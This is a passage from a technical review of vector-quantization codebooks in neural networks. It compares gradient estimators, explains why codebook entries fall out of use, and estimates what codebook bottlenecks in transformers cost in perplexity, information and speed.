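The last term has a value of zero but passes a share $\nu$ of the gradient to the code. With $\nu = 1$, as in Tamkin and colleagues' language models, the code gets the full gradient.

Huh and colleagues tested the changes on image classification with 100 classes, using two convolutional networks (AlexNet and ResNet18) and a small vision transformer:

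| Accuracy (%) | AlexNet | ResNet18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied gradient | 47.2 | 64.1 | 48.6 |
| + shared shift and scale | 55.7 | 70.4 | 52.8 |
| + alternating updates | 52.8 | 67.5 | 53.1 |
| + task gradient for codes | 49.2 | 66.0 | 51.3 |
| + replacing unused codes | 54.4 | 68.1 | 54.4 |
| All four | 57.9 | 71.0 | 56.7 |

Each change helps every network. The task gradient for codes, which the language models already have, helps least. Replacing unused codes, an older method that does not change the gradient, gives the largest single gain on the vision transformer. Much of the benefit in this table may therefore come from having more codes in use, and less from a better gradient.

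### Rotating the gradient

The straight-through estimator gives every activation that selects the same code the same gradient, whether the activation is close to the code or far from it. Fifty and colleagues' rotation trick makes the gradient depend on where the activation is. It treats quantization as a rotation $R$ that turns the activation to point along the code, followed by a change of length:

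$$\text{output} = \text{sg}\!\left[\frac{\lVert q \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert} R\right] h$$

The output is still exactly $q$. The backward pass rotates the gradient by the same angle in the opposite direction, so the gradient makes the same angle with $h$ as it did with $q$.

The activations (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both select the code (1, 0). If a longer output would lower the loss, a step of 0.1 with the straight-through estimator moves both activations to the right, to (0.7, 0.8) and (0.7, −0.8), so they stay 1.6 apart. The rotation trick moves each one directly away from the origin, to (0.66, 0.88) and (0.66, −0.88), which are 1.76 apart. If a shorter output would lower the loss, the rotation trick moves both towards the origin, and they end up 1.44 apart. Fifty and colleagues argue that spreading activations out can lead them to select unused codes, and that drawing them together reduces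 the quantization error.

In tests of 11 setups, mostly image models, there was no measurable difference in training time. In the best-known result, the FID of a VQGAN with 16,384 codes fell from 5.0 to 1.1, and the share of codes in use rose from 2% to 27%.

The trick's effect is less clear in a codebook transformer, which selects codes by cosine similarity. The outward and inward moves in the example change only the length of an activation, so they could not change which code such a layer selects. In a VQ-VAE with 1,024 codes, the trick improved FID from 106.1 to 85.7 when the model selected codes by distance, but only from 84.3 to 82.9 when it used cosine similarity. However, the trick improved FID from 29.2 to 11.2 in a transformer-based image model that also normalizes lengths.

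Unlike the straight-through estimator, the trick also depends on where zero is. In the earlier two-code example, the first step takes the activation from 0.55 to 0.40, where the layer selects code 0. The ratio $\lVert q \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ is then zero, so no gradient gets through and the activation stays permanently on the worse code. Adding 1 to the activation, the target, and both codes brings the oscillation back. Fifty and colleagues also warn that a code near zero may be more than 90 degrees away from an activation that selects it, in which case the rotation can reverse the gradient's overall direction.

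Other groups have found smaller benefits. In *SCAR-GS* (2026), which compresses 3D scenes, the rotation trick raised the images' signal-to-noise ratio from 24.6 to 24.7 decibels, but the straight-through estimator produced files 6% smaller.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Vali, Bäckström and Solin (2025), in *DiVeQ*, describe quantization as a move of a certain length in a certain direction:

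$$\text{output} = h + \lVert q - h \rVert \cdot \text{sg}[u]$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length 1 that points from the activation to the code, with a little random noise. The direction counts as a constant, but the length does not. Without the noise, the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial h} = I - uu^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{output}}{\partial q} = uu^\top$$

The two add up to the identity, so the method splits the gradient between the activation and the code. The code gets the part along the line joining them, and the activation gets the rest. In the two-code example everything lies on one line, so the activation stays at 0.55 while code 1 moves to 0.92 and then towards 0.6. The method needs neither a codebook loss nor a commitment loss.

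Vali and colleagues compared it with earlier methods under the same conditions. All the methods in the table below also replaced unused codes. The scores are FIDs for generated faces, with cautious training settings and with a learning rate ten times higher and batches four times larger:

| Method | 256 codes, cautious | 4,096 codes, cautious | 256 codes, fast | 4,096 codes, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
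| Copied gradient, codebook loss | 6.64 | 6.69 | 334 | 9.45 |
| Copied gradient, moving average | 6.86 | 6.24 | 8.42 | 9.41 |
| Rotation trick | 9.32 | 5.44 | 12.3 | 6.58 |
| Gumbel-softmax, hard forward pass | 8.47 | 5.47 | 309 | 155 |
| Random noise in place of the error | 81.5 | 48.9 | 78.4 | 49.6 |
| DiVeQ | 5.90 | 7.69 | 8.44 | 9.54 |

The random noise row shows an earlier method by two of the same researchers. It moves the activation by the right distance but in a random direction, and it does badly because the model trains on outputs that are not codes and then has to use codes. The rotation trick is the best method with 4,096 codes and among the weaker ones with 256. DiVeQ avoids the failures in the third column, but with 4,096 codes it scores slightly worse than the plain copied gradient. Small differences in the scores mean little because generation is random.

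The moving average performs well for such an old method. In a speech test with four codebook sizes, it matched or slightly exceeded DiVeQ on a standard measure of perceived quality at the three larger sizes, but it failed outright at the smallest, where DiVeQ did not.

A variant of DiVeQ places activations on the lines that join one code to the next, and often scores better. But even after training, its outputs can fall between codes, so a list of which codes are on would no longer describe them.

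*StableVQ* (2026) keeps the copied gradient but weakens it for activations that fit their code badly:

$$\text{output} = w h + \text{sg}(q - w h), \qquad w = \frac{d_{\min}}{\lVert h - q \rVert^2}$$

$d_{\min}$ is the smallest squared distance between a given code and any activation in the batch. If three activations select a code at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4, they receive 100%, 50% and 25% of the gradient. With a fixed codebook, training diverged under the ordinary estimator but stayed stable under the weighted version.

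However, in a test that started with all the codes packed into a very small range, the weighting alone cut the share of codes in use from 49% to 1.3% and worsened FID from 2.06 to 6.68. This is probably because the unstable activations had been drifting into the regions of unused codes, and the steadier ones no longer did. Combining the weighting with a loss that also moves unused codes brought every code into use and gave an FID of 1.72. Keeping that loss but replacing the weighting with a separate learning rate for the codebook gave nearly the same FID, 1.75.

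### When the layer adds several codes

The formulas so far replace an activation with one code. In a codebook transformer, $q$ is instead the sum of $k$ selected codes, and the straight-through formula still works. The gradient at the sum goes unchanged to the activation and, in Tamkin and colleagues' version, to each selected code.

Crossing a boundary now has a smaller effect. In the earlier example with four two-dimensional codes and $k = 2$, moving the activation from (2, 1) to (1, 2) changes the output from (2, 1) to (1, 2), because the code (0, 1) replaces (1, 0) while (1, 1) stays selected. With $k = 8$, a crossing usually changes one code out of eight. The oscillation from the two-code example can still happen, but each swing would affect a smaller part of the output.

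When $k$ codes are summed, it is harder to tell which ones caused an error, because every code gets the same gradient, even one that already matches the activation well. The codes can learn different things only because they appear in different combinations for other tokens. If all $k$ codes move to correct an error, the sum moves $k$ times as far as any one of them, so a learning rate that suits $k = 1$ could overshoot at $k = 100$.

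The moving-average update can't be used unchanged when the selected codes are summed. If both codes selected for the activation (4, 2) moved to (4, 2), their sum would be (8, 4), twice the activation. Each code would instead have to move to the average of what remains after subtracting the other selected codes from each activation.

Gumbel-softmax would need a version that draws $k$ different codes. The rotation trick could rotate the activation towards the sum of the codes, but not when they cancel out, as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) did for one activation in that example. The closest published test is probably Vali and colleagues' experiment with residual quantization, which adds one code from each of several codebooks, where each codebook quantizes the error left by the previous ones. DiVeQ again outperformed the older methods in that experiment.

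None of these comparisons put the codebooks inside a language model's layers. Most use image or audio autoencoders, where everything the decoder receives passes through the codebook. In Tamkin and colleagues' models, the residual stream bypasses the codebooks, the weights are already trained, and up to 24 layers of codebooks are applied in sequence. The straight-through estimator works well enough to train such a model, but their ablations varied the losses and the starting weights, not the estimator. It is therefore still unclear from these experiments how much of the accuracy lost with codebooks comes from the bottleneck and how much from the copied gradient.

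## Why codes fall out of use and how to keep them in use

A code that no activation selects gets no update, so it stays where it is and often is never selected again. A code is dead if nothing in the evaluation data selects it. In codebook collapse, a small part of the codebook receives nearly all selections.

Collapse can cancel the benefit of a larger codebook. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary VQ-VAEs on photographs of faces with three codebook sizes. Each model used about 600 codes (3.8% of 16,384, 1.2% of 50,000 and 0.6% of 100,000), and the reconstruction error hardly changed.

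### Two measures of usage

These percentages are the share of codes used, meaning the fraction of the codebook that at least one activation selects. This measure counts a code that comes on once the same as one that comes on a million times, so Fang and colleagues pair it with another. If $p_i$ is the share of all selections that go to code $i$, the effective code count is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{C} p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

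Papers usually call this measure codebook perplexity. It equals $C$ when all $C$ codes are selected equally often, and 1 when every selection is the same code. It is unrelated to how well a language model predicts text.

A codebook of ten codes shows why both measures are necessary:

| How the selections are divided | Share used | Effective code count |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to each code | 100% | 10.00 |
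| About 99.8% to one code, the rest to the other nine | 100% | 1.02 |
| 20% to each of five codes | 50% | 5.00 |
| 58% to one code, the rest to the other nine | 100% | 5.0 |

The effective counts of 10.00 and 1.02 come from an example by Fang and colleagues. At 1.02, no code is dead, but the layer gives the same output almost every time. An effective count of 5 can mean that half of the ten codes are dead or that all ten are in use.

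Both measures need careful interpretation in a codebook transformer. A layer that selects $k$ different codes for every token gives no code more than $1/k$ of the selections, so its effective count never falls below $k$. A code can also look dead because the sample is too small. Tamkin and colleagues counted active codes over 10,240 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 1.3 million tokens. A code selected once in ten million tokens would probably have looked dead.

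### How a code loses its activations

*Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) argues that codes fall out of use because activations move during training. As the encoder's weights change, it produces a different activation for the same input, which the paper calls encoder drift.

Suppose each code starts in the best possible position, at the mean of the activations that select it. If the encoder were frozen, the codes would stay there. But a training step on one input changes weights that all inputs share, so it also moves the activations of the other inputs. Their codes don't move, because the step updates only the codes that its own input selected.

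In a small example, two inputs, A and B, have activations 0 and 1, with a code exactly on each. Each step raises both activations by 0.4 and moves only the code selected for that step's input, halfway to that input's new activation.

| Step | Activation of A | Activation of B | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code nearest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Code 1 |
| Train on B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.20 | Code 1 |
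| Train on B | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.50 | Code 2 |
| Train on A | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.35 | Code 2 |

After two steps, A is 0.8 away from code 1 and 0.7 away from code 2. The third step trains on A, so it updates code 2 and leaves code 1 at 0. If the drift stopped here, code 2 would settle at 1.7, halfway between the activations, with an error of 0.5 on each, even though two codes could have represented both exactly.

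If every step trained on both inputs, both codes would move each time. Neither would fall more than 0.4 behind, and A would keep its code. Larger batches should therefore reduce collapse. Lu and colleagues found that FID improved steadily with batch size in a VQ-VAE with 64 codes. This fits the explanation, but FID doesn't measure dead codes directly.

Codes can also fall out of use at the start of training if they are far from the activations. Fang and colleagues drew activations from one disc and codes from another. When the discs were far apart, the activations selected only the few codes nearest to them, which made up 2% of the codebook and gave an effective count of 3.8. When the discs coincided, usage was 100% and the effective count was 344.9. Training increases early differences in usage because the selected codes move in among the activations while the others stay outside.

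Codes can fall out of use even if they start among the activations. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder until it converged, placed the codes with k-means, and then switched on quantization. Code usage still fell because the encoder kept changing. This may be why Tamkin and colleagues gained nothing from initializing their codes with k-means.

The same paper describes a feedback loop. As codes die, the remaining ones fit the activations less well. The larger error makes the copied gradient less accurate, which disturbs the encoder and can cause more drift. The paper tests this by varying the encoder's learning rate from a tenth to ten times its usual value. At high rates, the activations drifted further and changed codes more often, most of the codebook died, and the reconstructions became very bad. With two remedies in place, usage and FID stayed almost constant even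 though the drift still grew, so drift kills codes only when the codebook can't keep up with it.

These experiments used image autoencoders. Drift may be milder in a codebook transformer, because its weights are already trained and cosine similarity makes selection insensitive to changes in an activation's length. Its codes are also selected many times per step. Tamkin and colleagues' Wikipedia model selects eight codes per head for each of about 25,000 tokens in a batch, so each code in a codebook is selected 20 times on average. Codes for rare things are selected far less often, so they would still be vulnerable to drift.

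### Dead codes in codebook transformers

Tamkin and colleagues counted active codes in a four-layer model trained on *TokFSM*, the digit sequences from a machine with 100 states. It had a codebook on every attention head and MLP block, with $k = 1$ and 10,000 codes in each:

| Layer | Active codes in the four attention heads | Active codes in the MLP block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 45, 41, 49 | 11 |
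| 2 | 293, 367, 657, 460 | 1,027 |
| 3 | 1,482, 3,071, 1,103, 1,499 | 943 |
| 4 | 690, 282, 315, 1,233 | 247 |

Only 13,855 of the model's 200,000 codes (7%) were active. Much of this inactivity has a harmless explanation, although it looks like severe collapse. The first MLP block in this architecture runs in parallel with the first attention heads, so its output depends only on the current token. Tamkin and colleagues observed that this block's codes activate for individual tokens. Its eleven active codes presumably represent the ten digits and a special token, such as a start marker. With $k = 1$, no training method could have brought more codes into use in this block.

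Later layers can combine information from several digits, but they still have a limited number of things to represent. The data contain 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it, so thousands of entries in a 10,000-entry codebook were likely to go unused.

Only 64% of the codebook model's moves were valid, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks. A shortage of live codes is probably not the main reason for this gap, because a version with just 2,000 codes per codebook but $k = 4$ reached 76%.

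Tamkin and colleagues found that starting with a smaller codebook made accuracy worse, and they suggest that dead codes play some role in training. One possibility is that while activations are still changing, extra codes make it more likely that a useful code is nearby. The dead codes could still be deleted after training, since removing a code that is never among the top $k$ leaves every selection unchanged, at least on the data checked.

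In the one-layer *TinyStories* model, a few codes activated extremely often and many hardly at all. The frequencies appeared to follow a power law. Tamkin and colleagues compare this to Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank.

### Reviving and moving individual codes

The most direct remedy is to replace dead codes. The program records when the layer last selected each code. If a code goes unused for too long, the program overwrites it with an activation from the current batch. In the example with two inputs, code 1 could move from 0 to 1.2, and A would select it again.

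Replacing unused codes may be too slow for very large codebooks. Fang and colleagues tested a version that uses clustering to choose the codes' new positions. On faces, it used 11.7% of 16,384 codes but only 3.6% of 100,000. At the larger size, its quantization step also took 16 times as long as ordinary quantization.

*NSVQ* tries to move codes before they die. Besides updating the selected code $q_i$ for each activation $h_i$, it pulls the other codes towards that activation, with most of the pull going to those nearby. For $N$ activations of $d$ numbers each, the extra loss is

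$$L_{\text{NS}} = \frac{1}{Nd} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq q_i} p_{ij} \lVert \text{sg}[h_i] - c_j \rVert^2, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert h_i - c_j \rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(-\lVert h_i - c_m \rVert^2/\tau)}$$

Training treats the weights $p_{ij}$ as constants. The layer still outputs only the selected code, so the bottleneck is as narrow as before.

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient on a VQGAN with 65,536 codes, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

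| Training method | Share used | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| + moving unselected codes | 99.1% | 2.58 |
| + replacing dead codes | 100% | 2.24 |
| + freezing the encoder late in training | 100% | 2.10 |

Moving the unselected codes nearly eliminates dead codes by itself. Replacement raises usage by less than one percentage point more but still improves FID noticeably, so it must be doing more than bringing the last dead codes into use. Freezing the encoder ends the drift. Tamkin and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy when they froze their language models, but they froze them from the start, before the weights could adapt to the codebooks.

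In a codebook transformer, the extra loss would have the same memory problem as Gumbel-softmax. But selecting several codes already has a similar effect to the extra loss, because with $k = 8$ the seven next-best codes receive updates as well as the best one. This may keep more codes in use, but the *TokFSM* counts are for $k = 1$, so they can't be used to check this.

### Moving the whole codebook

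Another approach gives all codes some shared parameters, so that updating one code also moves the others. Huh and colleagues do this with a shared shift and scale. In the example, a shared shift would have raised code 1 to 0.5 by the time code 2 reached 1.5, and A would have kept its code.

A method called SimVQ fixes the codes at random starting values and trains only a matrix that multiplies them all. *Beyond Stationarity* points out that this restricts where the codes can go. If each code is a single number, the matrix is also a single number, which can stretch the codebook but can't change the relative distances between codes. In the example, multiplying by 1.5 would move code 2 from 1 to 1.5 but leave code 1 at 0.

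Lu and colleagues therefore replaced the matrix with TransVQ, a small transformer that takes the whole codebook as input and outputs new codes. On face images, with their largest codebook, TransVQ and SimVQ both used every code. When each code had only three numbers, TransVQ's FID was 17.4 and SimVQ's was 21.7. With 64 numbers per code, the scores were much closer, at 13.7 and 14.4, probably because a larger matrix can rearrange the codes more freely.

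Fang and colleagues leave the codes independent but add a loss that makes the codebook as a whole resemble the activations. It compares their means and spreads. In one dimension the loss is

$$L_W = \sqrt{(\mu_h - \mu_c)^2 + (\sigma_h - \sigma_c)^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations ($h$) and the codes ($c$). In more dimensions, covariance matrices take the place of the standard deviations. Every code affects the mean and spread of the codebook, so even a dead code gets a gradient. At the end of the example, the activations are at 1.2 and 2.2 and the codes at 0 and 1.35, which gives a loss of 1.04. The loss reaches zero when the codes are at 1.2 and 2.2 as well.

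The face models that had used only about 600 codes now used every code in their codebooks. The effective number of codes was 15,713 out of 16,384 in the smaller codebook and 93,153 out of 100,000 in the larger one. With the larger codebook, reconstruction error fell from 0.0118 to 0.0083, and the quantization step took only 18% longer.

The formula is exact only when the activations and codes both have Gaussian distributions. Fang and colleagues found that a Gaussian fit the face model well except in the extremes. When they tested activations in two separate clusters, code usage fell as the clusters moved apart. A variant that compares individual pairs of vectors performed better, but its computation grows with the square of the number of activations and codes. In a codebook transformer trained on *TokFSM*, the activations may well form separate clusters for different states, so matching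 only the mean and spread could leave many codes in the empty space between them.

### Doing without a codebook

Scalar quantization avoids dead codes by not learning any codes. The encoder outputs a short list of numbers, and the layer rounds each one to a fixed set of levels, which don't need to be updated as the activations change. Finite scalar quantization (FSQ) uses a few levels per number. Six numbers, three with eight levels and three with five, give $8^3 \times 5^3 = 64{,}000$ possible outputs. Lookup-free quantization (LFQ) keeps only the sign of each number, so 16 numbers give 65,536 possible outputs.

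*NSVQ* compares these methods with learned codebooks of about the same size, again on ImageNet:

| Method | Numbers per activation | Share used | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN | 128 | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| VQGAN with moving-average updates | 128 | 4.5% | 3.23 |
| VQGAN-FC | 128 | 1.4% | 5.33 |
| VQGAN-FC | 8 | 100% | 2.63 |
| LFQ | 16 | 100% | 2.88 |
| FSQ | 6 | 100% | 2.80 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.39 |
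| NSVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.10 |

Scalar quantization clearly beats a collapsed codebook but not a healthy one, which agrees with theory. A scalar quantizer's outputs form a grid, and a learned codebook of the same size could copy that grid exactly. The best codebook therefore can't have a larger error than the best grid, as Fang and colleagues show in their rate-distortion paper.

In VQGAN-FC, which compares activations and codes in a smaller space, code usage rose from 1.4% to 100% when the vectors shrank from 128 numbers to 8. This suggests that splitting an activation into chunks, each with its own codebook, could also keep more codes in use, since each codebook would match shorter vectors. This may be one reason grouping helped Tamkin and colleagues' MLP codebooks, although they attribute the benefit only to handling large vectors.

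Scalar quantization makes the state harder to interpret because every number has a level for every token, so a reader can't describe the state by naming the few codes that are on. The numbers may also be as hard to interpret as ordinary neurons.

### Usage and quality

Five rows in the table above have full usage, but their FIDs range from 2.10 to 2.88. The differences are larger in *Beyond Stationarity*, where a codebook of 64 codes with moving-average updates had full usage and an FID of 159, while a VQGAN-FC that used only 66% of its codes had an FID of 24. *NSVQ* trained image generators on top of different codebooks. The generator using SimVQ had an FID of 20.1, and the one using the plain VQGAN, with almost all its codes dead, did slightly better at 19.6.

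Fang and colleagues prove that a codebook with the lowest possible error has no dead codes, unless fewer codes could already represent every activation exactly. If a code were dead, one could lower the error by splitting a group of different activations that share a code and giving the dead code to one part. A codebook that uses every code can still have more error than necessary, because the codes may be badly placed.

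In language models, codes can go unused because they aren't needed. The first MLP block of the *TokFSM* model has only 11 possible activations, so 11 codes are enough, and using the other 9,989 would bring no improvement.

### Uneven usage when the aim is interpretability

A high effective code count, which image researchers usually want, is a questionable goal for a codebook that people are meant to read. Concepts in text differ enormously in frequency, so codes that match them should too. If all 10,000 codes in a codebook were in use, $k$ were 1, and the code frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, the most common code would take about 10% of the selections and the effective count would be only about 740. A low effective count in a text model is therefore weak evidence of collapse.

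Perfectly even usage would make a codebook of 10,000 codes harder to interpret, because each code would have to be active on one token in 10,000. A word that makes up 5% of the text would need 500 codes, and a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens would have to share its code with others. Some of the 500 codes might separate different uses of the word, but many would probably be near-duplicates.

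This arrangement makes sense for compression. Fang and colleagues use the result that, for long vectors and many codes, the density of codes in the best codebook roughly matches the density of activations. Common activations then get more codes, and codes are selected about equally often. Their matching loss pushes the codebook toward this even use, giving an effective count of 15,713 out of 16,384 codes.

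Even so, the power law in *TinyStories* doesn't show that its codebooks are healthy. Rare codes are most at risk from drift because the activations have more time to move between updates. In the Wikipedia model, a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens turns up in about one batch in four. If its code dies, its activations go to a neighbouring code, which then represents two concepts. The code frequencies could still follow Zipf's law as closely as they would if each concept had its own code.

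Replacing dead codes and moving unselected ones seem better suited to interpretable codebooks than matching distributions, since they can keep a rare code near its activations without requiring it to be as common as the others. But replacing codes after only a few batches without use will overwrite those for rare concepts that haven't come up yet, so the wait has to be longer.

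## What the bottleneck costs in perplexity, information and speed

Even a codebook with no dead codes discards part of the activation it replaces, which usually makes the model's predictions worse. Tamkin and colleagues measure this effect in loss and next-token accuracy. Converting the losses to perplexity makes them easier to judge.

### Perplexity

These are the Pythia models fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They all divide text into tokens in the same way, so their perplexities are comparable.

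| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Increase over first row | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 11.1 | | 50.5% |
| 410M, attention, $k = 64$ | 2.55 | 12.8 | 15% | 48.4% |
| 410M, grouped MLP, $k = 64$ in each of 16 groups | 2.57 | 13.1 | 17% | 48.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 15.2 | 36% | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention, $k = 8$ | 2.74 | 15.5 | 39% | 46.7% |
| 410M, MLP, $k = 100$ | 3.03 | 20.7 | 86% | 42.5% |

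With eight codes per head, the model gets about one more token in every 26 wrong. It predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size, even without counting the 246 million parameters in its codebooks. At $k = 64$, its loss is roughly midway between the losses of the two models without codebooks.

The claim that accuracy usually falls by less than 5% holds for three of the four codebook models here if it means percentage points. Relative to the original accuracy, the drop is 4% for two models, 8% for attention with $k = 8$, and 16% for the plain MLP version. Very small differences mean little, because the attention model with $k = 8$ scores 46.2% in the ablation experiments, half a point below its figure in this table.

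The grouped MLP model scores 6 points higher than the plain one, but grouping may not account for the whole difference. The grouped model also selects 1,024 codes per activation instead of 100, and it uses a higher learning rate for the codes, which raised accuracy by 4 to 5%. Tamkin and colleagues give no result for a plain MLP codebook trained at the higher rate.

On *TinyStories*, the apparent cost depends heavily on the baseline:

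| One-layer model | Loss | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no codebooks | 1.82 | 6.2 | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no codebooks | 1.57 | 4.8 | 59.3% |
| Attention, $k = 8$ | 1.66 | 5.3 | 57.9% |
| MLP, $k = 100$ | 1.57 | 4.8 | 59.5% |

Attention codebooks raise perplexity by 9% compared with the fine-tuned model, and MLP codebooks make no measurable difference. The fine-tuned model is the fair baseline because, like the codebook models, it had extra training on the stories and could adapt to the way Tamkin and colleagues prepare the data, such as how they pad short passages. Perplexity with attention codebooks is 15% lower than the pretrained model's, but the pretrained model did not have this extra training.

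MLP codebooks don't hurt performance here, which is surprising because they hurt it most on Wikipedia. One likely reason is that this model has only one layer, so the MLP block's output goes almost directly into the scores for the next token, and no later layer has to compute with a distorted input. The stories are also much simpler than encyclopedia articles.

### How much information gets through

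A codebook can pass on only as much information as it takes to say which codes are on. The order of the codes doesn't matter, because the layer adds them up, so the limit in bits is

$$\log_2 \binom{C}{k} = \log_2 \frac{C!}{k!\,(C-k)!}$$

With 10,000 codes, one selection carries at most 13.3 bits, which Tamkin and colleagues round up to 14. Eight selections carry at most 91 bits. They would carry 106 if their order were fixed, but the same eight codes have the same sum in all 40,320 possible orders, which removes 15 bits. For $k = 100$ selections, the limit is 804 bits.

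Tamkin and colleagues call this an "extreme bottleneck". It cuts the information in a single head's activation about elevenfold, from 1,024 bits (64 numbers) to 91. In a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, they write that it can cut an activation's information by a factor of more than 100. Dividing the 16,384 bits of a 1,024-number activation by 91 does give 180, but the 91 bits are for only one head.

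Counting all 16 heads in a layer gives a fairer comparison with the MLP codebooks:

| 410M model | Bits per layer | Bits per number | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, $k = 100$ | 804 | 0.8 | 20.7 |
| Attention, $k = 8$ | 1,456 | 1.4 | 15.5 |
| Attention, $k = 64$ | 8,866 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| No codebooks | 16,384 | 16 | 11.1 |

The narrowest bottleneck, on the MLP blocks, is about a twentyfold reduction and lowers accuracy by 8 points. None of these models comes near a hundredfold reduction. The MLP bottleneck also allows only about half as many bits as the attention codebooks with $k = 8$, which may be part of the reason MLP blocks seemed harder to quantize.

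Tamkin and colleagues write that their codebooks transmit much less than activations rounded to four bits per number, which would take 4,096 bits per layer. This is true at $k = 8$, where the codebooks transmit 1.4 bits per number, but false for attention at $k = 64$, where each head has about 554 bits, or nearly 9 per number. "Extreme" is therefore a fair description of the bottleneck at $k = 8$ but not at $k = 64$. With 512 of its 554 bits, a head could round each of its 64 numbers to one of 256 evenly spaced levels, with an error of at most 0.2% of the range. A shortage of bits is therefore probably not why perplexity is still 15% higher at $k = 64$. More likely causes are the way the layer selects and adds codes, and the inaccurate gradient used in training.

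The same calculation for the grouped MLP model requires the number of codes in each group, which Tamkin and colleagues don't state. They call the codebooks smaller, which could mean fewer codes or just shorter ones. With 10,000 codes per group, the limit would be 8,866 bits per layer, as for attention with $k = 64$. With 625 per group, or 10,000 in total, it would be about 4,700 bits. Both limits are higher than that of four-bit rounding.

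All these figures are upper limits. Some codes are selected far more often than others, so each selection carries less information. If code frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly, a selection from 10,000 codes would carry about 9.5 bits instead of 13.3. The formula also counts combinations that no activation can select. The earlier example with four two-dimensional codes has six possible pairs but only four possible outputs. The 16,384 bits for an ordinary activation are also an upper limit, since a model may not depend on the last few bits of every number.

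In the attention version, the residual stream and the MLP blocks also carry information that these limits don't cover. The codebooks do restrict communication between tokens, because attention heads are the only route from one token to another. But 91 bits is still enough, in principle, for each head to encode five earlier tokens exactly, since identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 16 bits.

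### Speed and memory

For every token, each head has to compare its activation with 10,000 codes. Tamkin and colleagues measured generation speed on one A100 GPU with 64 texts at a time. They tested both comparing the activation with every code and using FAISS, a library that finds the most similar vectors faster.

| Tokens per second | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 57.5 | 14.8 |
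| Codebooks with FAISS | 37.4 (−35%) | 7.2 (−51%) |
| Codebooks with full comparison | 27.9 (−51%) | 4.6 (−69%) |

With the full comparison, codebooks add about 18 milliseconds per token to the small model and 150 to the large one, roughly eight times as much. The large model also has eight times as many codebooks. The 70M model has six layers of eight heads, according to the table of Pythia models reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, so it has 48 codebooks, while the large model has 384. Each codebook therefore adds about 0.4 milliseconds per token in both models, and FAISS halves this.

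The slowdown is worse in the larger of these two models, but it won't necessarily keep growing with size. As a transformer gets wider, its weight matrices grow with the square of the width, while the number of heads usually grows only linearly. Codebooks of a fixed size would therefore take up a shrinking share of the computation. But Tamkin and colleagues suggest trying larger codebooks in larger models, which would partly offset that decrease. They also expect speedups from custom code and from approximate search, though the latter could sometimes select different codes.

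Codebooks also take up memory. The released attention model, taufeeque's *pythia410m_wikitext_attn_codebook_model*, is a 2.71 GB file, about the size expected for 656 million parameters at four bytes each. At that precision, 410 million parameters would take only about 1.6 GB.

Raising $k$ widens the bottleneck with much less computation and memory than adding codes. Doubling the codebook to 20,000 codes doubles its memory and the number of comparisons but adds only 8 bits per head. Doubling $k$ from 8 to 16 adds 77 bits and needs hardly any extra computation. However, a larger $k$ gives a person more codes to read. At $k = 64$, a head has as many active codes as its activation has numbers, and the full list for one token grows from 3,072 codes at $k = 8$ to 24,576.

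### Designs that avoid the slowdown

Quantization can make a transformer faster. *Transformer-VQ* (Lingle, 2024) quantizes only the keys, the vectors that a head compares with the current token to decide how much attention each earlier token gets. When many tokens share a key, the model can combine their value vectors once and reuse the result instead of going through every earlier token again. The model was over 3 times as fast as a comparable ordinary transformer on sequences of about 8,000 tokens and over 12 times as fast at 32,000. On PG-19, a collection of books, it reached a perplexity of 26.6, which Lingle describes as highly competitive. But the value vectors stay continuous, so the key codes don't describe what a head passes on.

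In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) criticize codebooks for this slowdown and for an altered architecture that doesn't fit well with existing software. Their own method restricts the model only during training, when learned gates keep the $k$ most relevant neurons or attention units in each group and switch off the rest. The training loss is the sum of the model's losses with and without this restriction. After training they remove the gates, which leaves an ordinary transformer that runs at full speed.

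In small models trained on *TinyStories*, Ferrao and colleagues found better scores on several interpretability tests without a significant loss of performance. However, the method keeps the speed by giving up the finite list of states. The finished model has continuous activations again, and they were less sparse overall than those of a normally trained model.

Codes can also be fitted to a language model's activations after training, without changing the model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trains a VQ-VAE on the hidden states of a frozen model. The model's later layers don't depend on the codes, so its predictions and speed don't change. Such work doesn't show how a built-in bottleneck would affect a model, even when it reports a "perplexity". *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports a perplexity of 139 for a codebook of 400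 codes, but this is the effective number of codes in use, not a measure of how well the language model predicts text.

### Costs that nobody has measured

The published losses for language models are for codebooks on either the attention heads or the MLP blocks, not both. On the Stanford AI Lab blog, Tamkin and colleagues describe placing codebooks after every head and every MLP block with little drop in accuracy, but they report no loss for the one-layer *TinyStories* model they trained this way. In their four-layer model of digit sequences, using both barely changed next-token accuracy at $k = 16$, but the share of valid moves came close to the original model's only at $k = 128$. The loss for a deep language model with both could be considerably higher than either figure in the Wikipedia table.

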